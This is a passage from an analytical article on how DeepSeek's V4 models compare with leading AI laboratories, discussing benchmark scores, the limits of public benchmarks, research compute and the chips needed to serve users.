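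DeepSeek has therefore done somewhat better than expected given its chips. The clearest case is the official V4-Flash, which was pretrained with a quarter less compute than V3 and scored 21 points higher 19 months later. It also beat the V4-Pro preview by 5 points, though the preview used almost four times as much pretraining compute. DeepSeek had redone only Flash's post-training since April, so that must explain how it overtook the larger model. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed whether the gain came from more compute or a better recipe.

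### What the benchmarks leave out

Percentage gaps on Epoch AI's index are hard to interpret because the index has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentages to almost nothing without changing any model. Kimi K3 scored 3.2 per cent below Claude Fable 5, then the leader, which corresponds to a lag of five months. The official V4-Pro scored 4.5 per cent below Claude Fable 5, which corresponds to a lag of eight months.

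Public benchmarks also cover only some of what a model can do, and developers choose which ones to report. In CAISI's tests, V4-Pro scored 74 per cent on research-level science questions, against 79 for GPT-5.5, but 32 per cent on a set of difficult hacking challenges, against 71. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 also fell well short of the best recent models at hacking, in the same month that it tied with one of them on Arena.

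Average scores can also make a model's weakness in knowledge hard to see. V4-Pro nearly matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on several reasoning tests but was far behind it on short factual questions.

Tests of a finished model don't measure how many ideas its developer can try. Amodei pointed out that laboratories use most of their chips on research rather than on the models they release. If DeepSeek had 20,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, as Liang said, they were enough for about 22 pretraining runs of V4-Pro's size in a year. A laboratory with 50 times as many could do over 1,000. It would use most of its chips for smaller experiments, but it could still recover from many more failed full-size runs.

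So far DeepSeek's lag has been steady, although the leaders' advantage in research compute would be expected to widen it in later models. Each additional experiment may be worth much less than the one before. Or the leaders' discoveries may reach DeepSeek through papers, departing staff and the outputs of their models. In that case, DeepSeek has benefited from part of the leaders' research compute, and its progress would slow if those discoveries stopped reaching it.

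Benchmarks also don't measure how many people a laboratory can serve. A laboratory needs enough chips for all its users at once, and in early 2025 DeepSeek at times used more chips to serve V3 and R1 than it had used to train V3. The cost of each answer is less of a difficulty. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the US model closest to it in ability and price, and found V4-Pro cheaper on 5 of 7 tests.

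Long reasoning makes this harder because longer answers occupy the chips for more time. V3.2-Speciale caught up with Gemini 3.0 Pro on Codeforces by writing much longer answers, but DeepSeek offered it only as a temporary service. Most users got the regular V3.2, which was rated about 300 points lower.
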